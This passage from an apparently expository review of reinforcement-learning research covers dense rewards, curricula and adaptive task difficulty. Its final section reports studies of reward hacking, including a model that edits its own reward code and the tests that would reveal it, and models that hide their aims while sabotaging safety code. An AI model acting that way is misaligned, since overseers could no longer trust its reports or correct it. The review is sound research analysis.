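Two additions shortened the flat period on HAS. The first was to store successful answers and put up to three of them back into the batch when the same puzzle came up again. The success rate started rising earlier but then took longer to reach its final level. The second was to also show the model its failed tests and let it continue its answer, which made the rise start even earlier but made training less stable. Storing answers can't help with PREPEND because there are no successes to store.

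### Searching a star-shaped graph

Prakash and Buvanesh used a puzzle in which several arms meet at a central node. The prompt lists the connections as pairs of numbers and names the node at the end of one arm. The model must give the path from the centre to that node. In a small example, the connections include 97–81 and 81–252, so the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. A person could easily work backwards from the end of the arm, because each node has only one onward connection. The hard version has ten arms, with ten nodes on each path.

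Prakash and Buvanesh used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five rollouts per prompt. They first trained it with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but the model never succeeded. They then tried three methods that might have helped.

| Method | What it adds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | credits each step with the change in the chance of success, estimated from three new continuations | every continuation failed, so every credit was zero |
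| Progress Rewards | does the same, but a separate policy, the *prover*, writes the continuations | the standard prover also failed every time |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | rewards at least one success in N attempts, to encourage variety | the model repeated characters or learned nothing |

All of these methods worked on a version with three arms and three nodes per path, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time. A basic coding error therefore probably didn't cause the failures, though Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the implementations themselves.

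The first two methods measure progress by the chance of eventual success. If that chance is zero both before and after a step, the step gets no credit even if it was a good one. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this explanation by replacing the prover with two stronger models, one that solved about 65% of the hard puzzles and one that solved about 85%. About half the steps got non-zero credit with the weaker of the two, and about 60% with the other. But the model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from this model. A capable prover may recover from a bad step or continue from a good one in a way the model can't imitate.

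They attribute the breakdown of Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning to very large negative updates when almost every attempt fails. Their formula suggests a slightly different cause, because with N = 8 the weight on a failed attempt stays between 7 and 8 whatever the failure rate. The breakdown seems to come from having no successes to balance the failures, so the method makes everything the model writes less probable without making any correct answer more probable. Limiting the weights and holding the model closer to its starting point prevented the breakdown, but the model still didn't learn the task.

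### Easier examples

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and mixed easier puzzles into the training set in equal proportions.

| Easier puzzles in the mixture | Result on the hard puzzles |
|---|---|
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | learned to solve them |
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | no success |
| 5 arms, 2 nodes per path | no success |
| All three kinds | learned to solve them |

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. When the easy graphs had two arms, the model often explored only two branches before answering. When they had two nodes per path, the answer was already in the list of connections, so the model learned to look it up and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. As with COMPR in Manufactoria, the model could learn from the easier problems, but it learned an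 approach that didn't work on the hard ones.

Much of the improvement came from transfer. The prover that reached 65% on the hard puzzles had trained only on puzzles with five arms and five nodes. At that success rate, about 88% of groups of five rollouts contain both a success and a failure, so the hard puzzles themselves can provide a training signal. The prover that reached 85% had trained on an equal mixture of the two sizes.

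Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty when it isn't clear which one will transfer. This is sensible if the collection is small, as it was here. With hundreds of loosely related tasks, most of the computation could go to tasks that don't help the model learn the target. The approach also requires a related task that the model can sometimes solve, and the evidence comes from one small model and one artificial puzzle.

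### How both results can hold

The two experiments tested very different kinds of dense reward, which is why their results seem to conflict. In Manufactoria, the partial credit came from running the program on test tapes, so two failed programs could get different rewards even if the model had no chance of fixing either. In graph search, the step rewards came from estimated chances of success, which were all zero. To get past the zero-reward barrier, a reward has to distinguish between failures. Those differences in reward must also lead towards complete solutions that the model can produce, as the failures of the strong provers and of partial credit on PREPEND show.

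In both experiments, easier tasks in the curriculum could replace a dense reward if they taught the right skill, but easy tasks of the wrong kind didn't help.

Nobody has yet tested this explanation properly, which would require running both tasks with the same model, the same number of generated tokens and several runs per method. For graph search, a checking program could score each answer by the fraction of the correct path it reproduces before its first mistake, and training could later switch to pass-or-fail scoring. An answer that chose the right arm and then went wrong would earn more than one that chose the wrong arm, so the reward would distinguish between failed answers from the start of training. The corresponding test in Manufactoria would use VinePPO.

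If the explanation is right, the path credit should work in graph search and VinePPO should fail on HAS. If the path credit also fails in graph search, its success in Manufactoria may depend on something specific to program tests, or on the larger model. Experiments on both tasks should also try training on related easier puzzles, to compare how much training each remedy needs.

### Partial credit from a hidden solution

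A program can earn partial credit by passing some of its tests, but an attempt at a mathematics problem usually has only a final answer to check. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) award partial credit by comparing attempts with human-written solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The model sees only the problem. A second copy of the model, the judge, also sees the human solution and scores the attempt from 1 to 5 for how much of that solution's approach it contains. This score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward for the first 230 steps. For the next 500 steps, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

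The table gives the percentage of test problems solved per attempt after both stages. The methods differ only in the first stage.

| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 46.5 | 51.4 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Imitating the human solutions | 26.6 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| Final-answer reward (GRPO) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| Self-distillation | 55.6 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 35.2 |
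| Judge scores whole attempt | 59.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| Judge scores each part | 58.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that sees the solution. Self-distillation and imitation use the same human solutions as the judge, so access to solutions doesn't explain the judge's advantage over both methods. The gains over GRPO are consistent but moderate. Each AIME has 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem.

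The judge is much more accurate when it is given the correct solution. Xiang and colleagues averaged how often it scored wrong answers too high and how often it scored right answers too low. On mathematics, this error was 17.8% with the correct solution, 39.2% with no solution and 50.4% with the solution to another problem, which is no better than guessing.

The version that scores each part credits the first part with its own score minus the final score, and each later part with the change in score. Xiang and colleagues subtract the final score so that the first credit doesn't dominate the update. If the scores after three parts are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, the credits are −0.25, 0.5 and −0.25. The credits always add up to zero, as in potential-based shaping, but the model still gets a signal because each part receives only its own credit. However, an opening gets a negative credit whenever the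 attempt ends with a higher score, which seems wrong if the opening made the improvement possible.

The judge was less useful for code. In a test of the first stage alone with an 8-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores raised success on a coding benchmark from 36.5% to 41.9%, while rewards from running the code raised it to 55.0%. Xiang and colleagues note that unfinished code may not run and that a correct program can look very different from the human-written one. The model already solved more than a third of the benchmark problems, so the strict reward probably had plenty of successes to reinforce. Manufactoria's partial credit avoids both problems because it depends on what a program does, not on how closely it resembles a reference solution.

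### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The two experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at what its *base model*, the model before this training, could already do. The paper compared the two models' pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual problems as k increased. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

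Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but average pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a competition test, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved. But a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions scored higher than its base model at every k.

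Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers on one AIME. They found at least one valid derivation for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, although the sample is small.

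ProRL, a 2025 project, supports the other side. Sun and colleagues report that its prolonged training extended what a model could do on puzzles where the base model did badly. They add that much of such evidence comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what caused the gain.

Manufactoria is cleaner evidence because the model went from 0% to 100% on a single family of puzzles without a stronger model's solutions, and guessing a complete program is practically impossible. But this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about current methods, because they mostly studied pass-or-fail rewards, which also failed in Manufactoria. The new ability also has limits. In the bouncing-ball tasks, the trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, up from almost none, but it still solved almost none that required a new kind of solution,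 such as a path that repeats exactly.

The dense-reward results that Clay and colleagues also present as evidence against Yue and colleagues are less convincing. Their model started with a 3.9% success rate on the competition problem, so its pass@128 was already about 99%, and the version that started near zero stayed there. The experiment shows that dense rewards can make a rare behaviour common, which is useful but is not the point in dispute.

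Cai, Fang and colleagues combined a curriculum with help from a stronger model in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They sampled 256 attempts at each problem from the model being trained and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed for its first success. They then chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved in 256. The model learned from the stronger model's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then trained with GRPO on a wider range. They repeated this process three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, it raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points.

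This shows that a little outside help can make a large difference, but not that reinforcement learning alone expands what a model can do. The model also received a small amount of training on a teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that this kind of training expands a model's abilities.

Results may differ for agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts k and the number of rounds T in which the agent can interact with its environment. On tasks where the agent must gather information in several dependent steps, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with k. On simpler tasks, the results matched what Yue and colleagues had found. The paper concludes that each side of the debate is right about a different type of task.

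But a growing lead doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned a new skill. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 70% to 90%. The base model then completes the task in 0.08% of attempts and the trained model in 12%.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 12% | 12 |
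| 256 | 18% | nearly 100% | 82 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost 0 |

In this example, training only made the agent more reliable at steps it could already perform. Someone who stopped at 256 attempts might conclude that it had gained a new ability, because they would see its lead over the base model widen. The added reliability still matters to a user who can make only a few attempts, since the trained agent finishes the task about one time in eight and the base model almost never does.

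## Tasks that adapt to the agent in language-model training

In the graph-search experiments, easier puzzles helped a language model start learning a hard one, but the researchers had to choose those puzzles by hand. A puzzle that helps early in training also stops helping later. With GRPO and groups of eight rollouts, a task that the model solves half the time gives a learning signal in 99% of groups. Once the model solves it 95% of the time, only 34% of groups give a signal, because all eight rollouts succeed in the rest.

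A common answer is *dynamic sampling*, in which the trainer generates more groups than it needs and discards those whose rewards are all equal. The model still has to produce the discarded groups, and *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) notes that generating rollouts is usually the bottleneck in this kind of training. Several recent systems instead change the tasks as the model improves.

### A difficulty limit that rises

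For RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand. Each has a prompt template, a generator that produces new problems at any difficulty level d from 0 upwards, and a checker that scores the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, the list length grows roughly as 3 × 1.1ᵈ. The model must answer without running code, but the checker may run code. Some problems are also much easier to check than to solve. For an integration problem, the generator creates a function and gives the model its derivative, and the checker only has to differentiate the model's answer.

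Each environment has its own range of levels, from ℓ to h, and both limits start at 0. Every new problem gets a random level from this range. The program counts the attempts at level h (b) and the correct ones among them (a). When b reaches eight times the number of rollouts per problem, it applies this rule:

if a/b ≥ 0.9, then h ← h + 1, and ℓ ← h − 3 if the range now holds more than four levels

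It then resets both counts to zero, whether or not the limit has risen. Suppose the range is 2 to 5 and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Eight problems at level 5 give 128 attempts. If at least 116 are correct, the range becomes 3 to 6, and otherwise it stays the same.

By then the model has passed three of the four levels in the range, so RLVE gives it many problems that would rank low under a score such as p(1 − p). Zeng and colleagues also use dynamic sampling, which removes groups in which every answer is right.

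The rule can't make an environment easier than level 0. In some environments, partial credit helps because two failed answers can earn different rewards. In sorting, for example, a list of N numbers with x of them in the right place earns (x/N)¹⁰, so eight right out of ten earns about 0.11. But when Zeng and colleagues trained several models on 256 environments at once, the upper limits after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, so in some environments a model had still not passed the easiest level.

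### Comparing RLVE with fixed difficulty

Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on sorting and multiplication, and compared RLVE with three fixed difficulty ranges: 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. When the range was too easy, the share of prompts that gave a learning signal eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was too hard to master within the budget, some prompts still gave one, but far fewer than with RLVE.

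The widest range was a weak baseline because half of its problems were too hard for the model to solve. A sorting problem has about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 41,000 at level 100. The range from 0 to 20 is a better comparison, and it had an advantage because the test problems came from levels 0 to 19. RLVE did about as well as training on this range, or better.

In the runs on 256 environments, RLVE beat training on a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20 for all four models tested, measured on 50 environments that none of them had trained on. None of RLVE's upper limits had risen above 12, so at least 38% of the control's problems were harder than any that RLVE used. A closer control would give each environment its own fixed range, based on the levels RLVE reached there. Zeng and colleagues object that nobody could tune hundreds of ranges by hand. That is a good practical reason to use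 RLVE, but it doesn't show whether the gradual increase in difficulty matters or only the right average difficulty.

For RLVE's best-known result, Zeng and colleagues compared two ways to continue training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that its developers had trained for over 20,000 GPU hours, until it stopped improving. About 1,100 GPU hours of RLVE on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours of the original training raised it by only 0.49. But the two runs differ in their tasks as well as in whether the difficulty adapts. When difficulty adapted in every run, models trained on more environments (4, 16, then 256) did better on unseen ones, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. Some of the 3.37 points, perhaps most of them, may therefore come from the variety of the environments.

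### Rewriting tasks by success rate

Office software has no setting for difficulty. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite the tasks instead. The agent first explores a program and looks through files collected from the web. GPT-5 uses these records to write 256 tasks, and the agent trains on them for 75 updates. The agent then attempts each task several times, and GPT-5 writes the next set according to the success rates:

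- If the agent usually succeeds, the new task needs more skills or more steps.
- If it sometimes succeeds, the new task needs the same skills in a different situation.
- If it rarely succeeds, GPT-5 splits the task into simpler ones.

No program can check such varied tasks, so a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judges each attempt from screenshots, the agent's actions and the differences between the initial and final states.

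The table gives success rates on benchmark tasks for Impress, a presentation program. The untrained agent scored 31.1%.

| Training tasks | 75 updates | 150 updates | 225 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sets, rewritten by success rate | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New sets, without success rates | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| First set throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

New tasks are clearly better than old ones here. Xue and colleagues also credit matching difficulty to the agent, but the evidence for that is weaker. The full method ended 4.3 points ahead of a version whose new tasks were written without success rates, but it was already 4.4 points ahead after 75 updates. After that, the full method improved by 6.5 points and the other version by 6.6. As they describe the method, no success rates existed when GPT-5 wrote the first set of tasks, so the lead may come from a better first set.

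### Allowing longer interaction

Another way to control difficulty is to limit how long the agent may interact with its environment. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentGym-RL (2025) gradually raises this limit. A designer could raise the limit on a fixed schedule, which requires no measure of success, or when the agent reaches a target.

A short step limit reduces the computation spent on each failed attempt. An agent that wanders without finishing the task uses 50 steps per attempt under a limit of 50 but only ten under a limit of ten, so the same computation allows five attempts instead of one. Tasks that need 20 steps remain impossible until the limit rises to at least 20.

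The limit can also change which policy is best. Suppose a quick guess takes 4 steps and succeeds 40% of the time, while a careful search takes 12 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. Guessing is better under a limit of 10 steps, and searching becomes better when the limit rises to 20, but by then the agent may rarely try searching.

Yu and colleagues train agents on progressively longer tasks in a fixed order. The agents start with tasks inside one online service, move on to tasks that span two services and then three or more, and finally also have to ask a user for information. The average reference solution grows from about 5 turns to about 14. After training on 2,954 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.8 on a shopping-planning benchmark, up from 1.7. This gain combines the effects of the training data and the task order.

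### Wrapping a fixed environment

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, leave the environment and its checker as they are and put an adjustable layer between them and the agent. The layer has three kinds of component. In a household task where the agent has to put a clean mug on the desk, they work like this:

- A *Stage* makes some moves before the episode starts, such as hiding the mug in a drawer.
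- A *Contract* changes what the agent may do or see, for example by cutting the description of the room to two sentences.
- A *Chain* adds another task, such as heating a potato, and counts the episode as a success only if the agent completes both.

A language model reads the agent's attempts, looks for a weakness, writes a Stage or a Contract to address it, and tests the result with new attempts. It rejects versions that are impossible or too easy. The attempts provide more information than a success rate, so two agents that both fail 60% of the time may get different changes.

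Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on either wrapped environments or the original ones. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, training on the wrapped versions gave 87.9% success on familiar kinds of task, compared with 81.4% for training on the originals. On held-out kinds, training on the originals gave slightly better results, 89.6% compared with 88.8%. On a shopping simulator, training on the wrapped versions gave 67.4%, compared with 66.0% for the originals. The paper's headline gain of 9.0 points comes from another experiment, which left the model's weights unchanged and gave it written advice drawn from earlier attempts.

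The control used only the unchanged environments, so the gain on familiar tasks could come from targeting the agent's weaknesses or just from more variety. Adding random Stages and Contracts to the control would help distinguish these explanations.

A model can also diagnose its own failures. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learns to plan routes for two agents on a grid with holes. After each round, it reads a breakdown of its errors and sets the map sizes, the number of holes and the share of puzzles in which one agent has to wait for the other. On puzzles with three agents, 51.7% of its answers were valid, compared with 40.4% for a model trained with randomly chosen settings. Chen and colleagues also found that the partly trained model chose better settings than the original model did. Random settings are a weak baseline, however,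 because they may produce few useful puzzles.

### When the reward model changes too

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train the agent and its reward model together while a third model rewrites the tasks. The final outcome O of an attempt is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model judges each step three times, and each judgement Sⱼ is 1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The reward for the step is

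R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3

and each judgement earns the reward model R × Sⱼ.

Suppose an attempt fails and the judgements of one step are 1, 1 and −1. Then R = −1 + ⅓ = −⅔. The two favourable judgements each receive a reward of −⅔ and the unfavourable one receives ⅔, so training makes the reward model less likely to judge that step favourably. If all three judgements had been favourable, R would have been zero. R never has the opposite sign to O, so a favourable judgement of a good step in a failed attempt never receives a positive reward. The reward model learns to predict the outcome, so its scores are useful as progress estimates but not as an independent check on each step. Giving the judgements four times as much weight when training the reward model raised its accuracy on step quality from 55.5% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on final outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

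The system tries to make a task harder when the agent's success rate is above 0.8 and easier when it is below 0.2. It replaces the task with a harder version only if that version lowers the success rate but keeps it above 0.2, and with an easier version only if that version raises the rate but keeps it below 0.8. The rewriting model also receives a summary of the steps that the reward model criticised, so it can add a hint about a specific mistake.

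| What changes during training | Computer tasks | Held-out computer tasks | ALFWorld | Held-out ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 16.1% | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% | 51.1% | 59.3% |
| Agent and reward model | 49.6% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 60.2% | 63.6% |

Changing the tasks adds 2.5 and 4.6 points on the familiar tasks, but only 1.3 and 1.8 on the held-out ones. The held-out gains are better evidence, at least for computer use, because the agent appears to have trained on the 230 familiar computer tasks.

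### Old and noisy difficulty estimates

An adaptive system acts on past success rates. In RLVE, an environment with a full range of four levels needs about 32 problems to collect the eight at its upper limit. Since RLVE chooses among 400 environments at random, that takes about 12,800 problems in all, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. The model usually improves, so tasks based on the old estimate are too easy. But RLVE has no rule for lowering a limit, so if training on other environments made the model worse at sorting, the sorting problems would stay as hard as before.

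Small samples can also make a new task look harder than it is. Suppose the agent solves a task 90% of the time and happens to succeed on all eight attempts. The system then generates a version meant to be harder, but the agent solves that one 90% of the time too. In eight attempts at the new version, the agent has a 57% chance of failing at least once, so under RLAnything's acceptance rule the version would usually count as harder.

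When estimates of task difficulty are poor, a growing share of groups have identical rewards during training. A trainer that filters out these groups should record how many it discards, because the remaining batches can look normal even when most of the computation is wasted.

### Broken tasks and selective checkers

Generated tasks can be impossible, ambiguous or wrongly checked. Human reviewers found 94% of a sample of 144 tasks from Xue and colleagues' system valid. Wang and colleagues gave the rewritten tasks in RLAnything to a stronger model, which solved 94% to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts. The unsolved tasks may be impossible or just very hard. The solved tasks may also be faulty, because the checker may have accepted a wrong answer.

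Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models to build environments but went back to writing them by hand. The models had trouble writing clear instructions, reliable generators and checkers that could handle varied answers. RLVE is sensitive to such faults. If a checker randomly rejects one in four correct answers at some level, even a perfect model will average only 75% there and almost never reach 90% over 128 attempts. The limit then does not rise, although the model has nothing left to learn at that level.

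Wrongly accepted answers are harder to notice. When Xue and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers, 98% of the attempts it accepted in the first round of training had succeeded, compared with 89% in the second and 96% in the third. On a set of attempts by OpenAI's o3, only 42% of those the judge accepted had succeeded, even though it agreed with the benchmark's own rules on 89% of the set. Most of o3's attempts failed, so the judge could reach a high rate of agreement by correctly rejecting them.

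Broken tasks are also more common among the hardest ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated tasks are broken, and the agent usually fails on those and on 190 others. A system that keeps only these 240 tasks has a set in which 21% are broken. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built a task generator called GRADUS, collected tasks that had passed the system's own checks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at most five of eight attempts. Human reviewers judged 87.5% of the airline tasks, 90.5% of the in-car assistant tasks and all of the retail tasks to be correct.

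Keeping only tasks that some agent has solved filters out broken tasks, but it also removes difficult ones. Yu and colleagues keep a task if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts, so a sound task's chance of being kept depends on how often the agent solves it.

| Agent's success rate | Chance that the task survives |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

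Ping and colleagues call such a check a "hidden curriculum selector" because it unintentionally shifts the training set towards easy tasks. Their system repairs rejected tasks and tests them again. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted at first, but 75% and 83% of those recovered in the next two rounds. The repair step raised the trained model's success rate on a telecoms benchmark from 71% to 75%. The gain is modest given the variation between runs, but the change in the mix of tasks is large.

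Comparing the difficulty of proposed and accepted tasks would reveal this kind of selection. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, find that researchers have good methods for testing whether generated environments are correct, but have done much less to measure their diversity, complexity and realism.

### Skills that fade

When the task mixture changes, the agent can lose skills it no longer practises. Xue and colleagues trained one agent on Impress, then on the mathematics program KAlgebra and finally on the spreadsheet program Calc.

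| Training so far | Success on Impress | Average over six programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 19.5% |
| Impress | 40.7% | 23.9% |
| Impress, KAlgebra | 36.7% | 25.1% |
| Impress, KAlgebra, Calc | 33.9% | 25.9% |

The agent lost 6.8 of the 9.6 points it had gained on Impress, while its average over all six programs kept rising. Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, which is fair for the average but not for Impress. Another model lost less, scoring 39.2% on Impress after training there and 37.3% after training on four more programs.

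RLVE is less exposed to this problem within an environment, because Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that solving a harder problem includes solving an easier one. For example, a model that can sort 11 numbers can also sort ten. Office programs don't build on one another like this. When RLAnything replaces a task, practice on the original also stops. Keeping a fixed share of earlier tasks in the mixture would reduce the risk, as DiCode did by always using 20% of its training steps for the real game. The trainer also has to measure each old skill separately, since an average can hide the loss of one skill.

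### What developers disclose

Outside researchers can check much of this work. For example, Zeng and colleagues released their code and environments. But they could compare RLVE with continued ProRL training only because ProRL's developers gave them the later version of the model.

It is much harder to find out how developers choose tasks for their leading models. Zeng and colleagues cite the 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as an example of a curriculum that reorders a finite set of existing problems by difficulty. Employees of other leading developers have published adaptive methods too. Most of the EnvHarness team works at Google Cloud, and several members of the CrossEnv team work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. But EnvHarness used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and left Google's Gemini models unchanged, and CrossEnv trained models of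 at most 8 billion parameters. Neither paper shows how Google or Alibaba selects tasks for its largest models.

To check whether a difficulty curriculum improved a leading model, an outsider would need the tasks and their checkers, the success rates at which tasks entered and left the training mixture, and the results of a run that used a fixed mixture and the same amount of compute. Knowing that the developer ordered its problems by difficulty is not enough.

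### Faster learning or new abilities

Most of these results are average success rates, which rise both when a model solves new tasks and when it becomes more reliable at old ones. RLVE's controls are mainly evidence of faster learning. The model did stop learning from the fixed range of 0 to 1, but that range contained no hard problems. When the fixed range covered the whole test, RLVE did as well or better within the same budget, and the paper doesn't identify any problems that a model could learn to solve only with RLVE.

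Two other comparisons show stronger signs of a ceiling. Continued training on ProRL's old problems brought almost no improvement for more than three times the computation, and the agent that kept practising its first set of Impress tasks got worse. In both cases, more time on the same tasks seems unlikely to have closed the gap. But the Impress agent also kept improving when it trained on new tasks written without using success rates, so fresh tasks may be enough to get past the ceiling.

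RLAnything includes an example that comes closer to showing a new ability. An agent failed every attempt at a computer task, then sometimes succeeded after the system added hints to the instructions. Showing that the curriculum had taught the agent the original task would require testing it again without the hints.

A proper test of whether an adaptive order does more than save time would start with tasks that the model never solves in many attempts, as in the Manufactoria experiment. One group of models would train on a fixed mixture of these tasks and easier versions of them, and another would train on the same mixture in an adaptive order. Both groups would use the same number of rollouts, with several runs each. The adaptive order would have done more than save time if only the adaptive group ever solved the original tasks, even when the other group trained for longer.

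## What a curriculum of exploitable tasks teaches

The right sequence of tasks has taught walkers and language models skills that direct training did not. A sequence of tasks might teach unwanted behaviour in the same way. A faulty checker sometimes lets a model earn full reward without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. A model may almost never find the most serious exploits by chance, but practice on minor ones could help the model find them.

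### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a curriculum of exploitable tasks. They trained a language-model assistant on four kinds of task in turn, each of which rewarded a more serious form of gaming than the last.

| Stage | What earned the reward |
|---|---|
| Political flattery | agreeing with the user's apparent politics |
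| Flattery about work | rating a user's work higher than it deserved |
| Altered checklist | marking unfinished tasks as done in the list that set the score |
| Altered checklist, against instructions | doing the same without permission |

In the final test, which never appeared in training, a user asked for a small change to some files, and the model could also edit the code that calculated its own reward. After all four stages, the model changed that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of those trials it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not gone through the stages never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials. At the 95% confidence level, its true rate could be as high as 0.003%, so the stages raised the rate at least 45-fold.

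A tampering rate of 0.14% would be high enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior. If tampering had earned reward in training, with 16 rollouts per GRPO group, about one group in 46 would have contained a case, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 for the comparison model. But Denison and colleagues kept this test out of training, so the experiment shows that gaming spreads to a new task but doesn't show what happens once the model is rewarded for tampering.

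The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of stage order. A model trained on the same four kinds of task in shuffled order might have tampered just as often.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the assistant not to game the early stages, which made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the curriculum did not prevent tampering either.

### Exploits in production environments

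In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding environments from Anthropic's training of its Claude models, chosen because they were exploitable. They first taught a model about certain exploits, through synthetic documents or hints in its prompt, then trained it in these environments with reinforcement learning until it exploited them routinely.

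When the model began exploiting those environments much more often, it also misbehaved more on unrelated tests. In about half of its answers to a question about its goals, the model reasoned about how to appear well-intentioned while hiding other aims. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

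Preventing the exploits kept the misbehaviour from spreading, and more varied safety training also helped. A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, left the exploits in place but added a statement to the training prompt that using them was acceptable. The model still exploited the environments more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The wider effects of rewarding nearly the same behaviour therefore depended heavily on how the prompt described it.

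The environments were real, but the researchers had given the model knowledge of the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them on its own.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) covers four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models regularly learned to exploit the tasks, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models framed an innocent colleague in 65% of attempts at one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of attempts at three others. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help.

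*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) came closer to the original result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to exploit the tests became more misaligned, while models trained on a repaired version of the problems did not. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to exploit the tests.

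Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that exploiting spread to environments built quite differently from those in training, but they did not see the more extreme misbehaviour. Together, these studies are better evidence that exploiting carries over to new tasks than that it makes a model generally malicious.

### The same problems in a different order

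The clearest evidence about task order comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a known fault in the checker. A program earned 0.5 for compiling, and 3 more if it either passed the proper tests or met a weaker check that the fault exposed. *SimHack* defines the *onset* of exploiting as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts used the fault.

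Changing only the order of the problems considerably changed when exploitation began. Starting with easy problems, which is standard advice for a curriculum, made it begin earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late and close together, and the model finds few legitimate solutions to them that could compete with the exploits.

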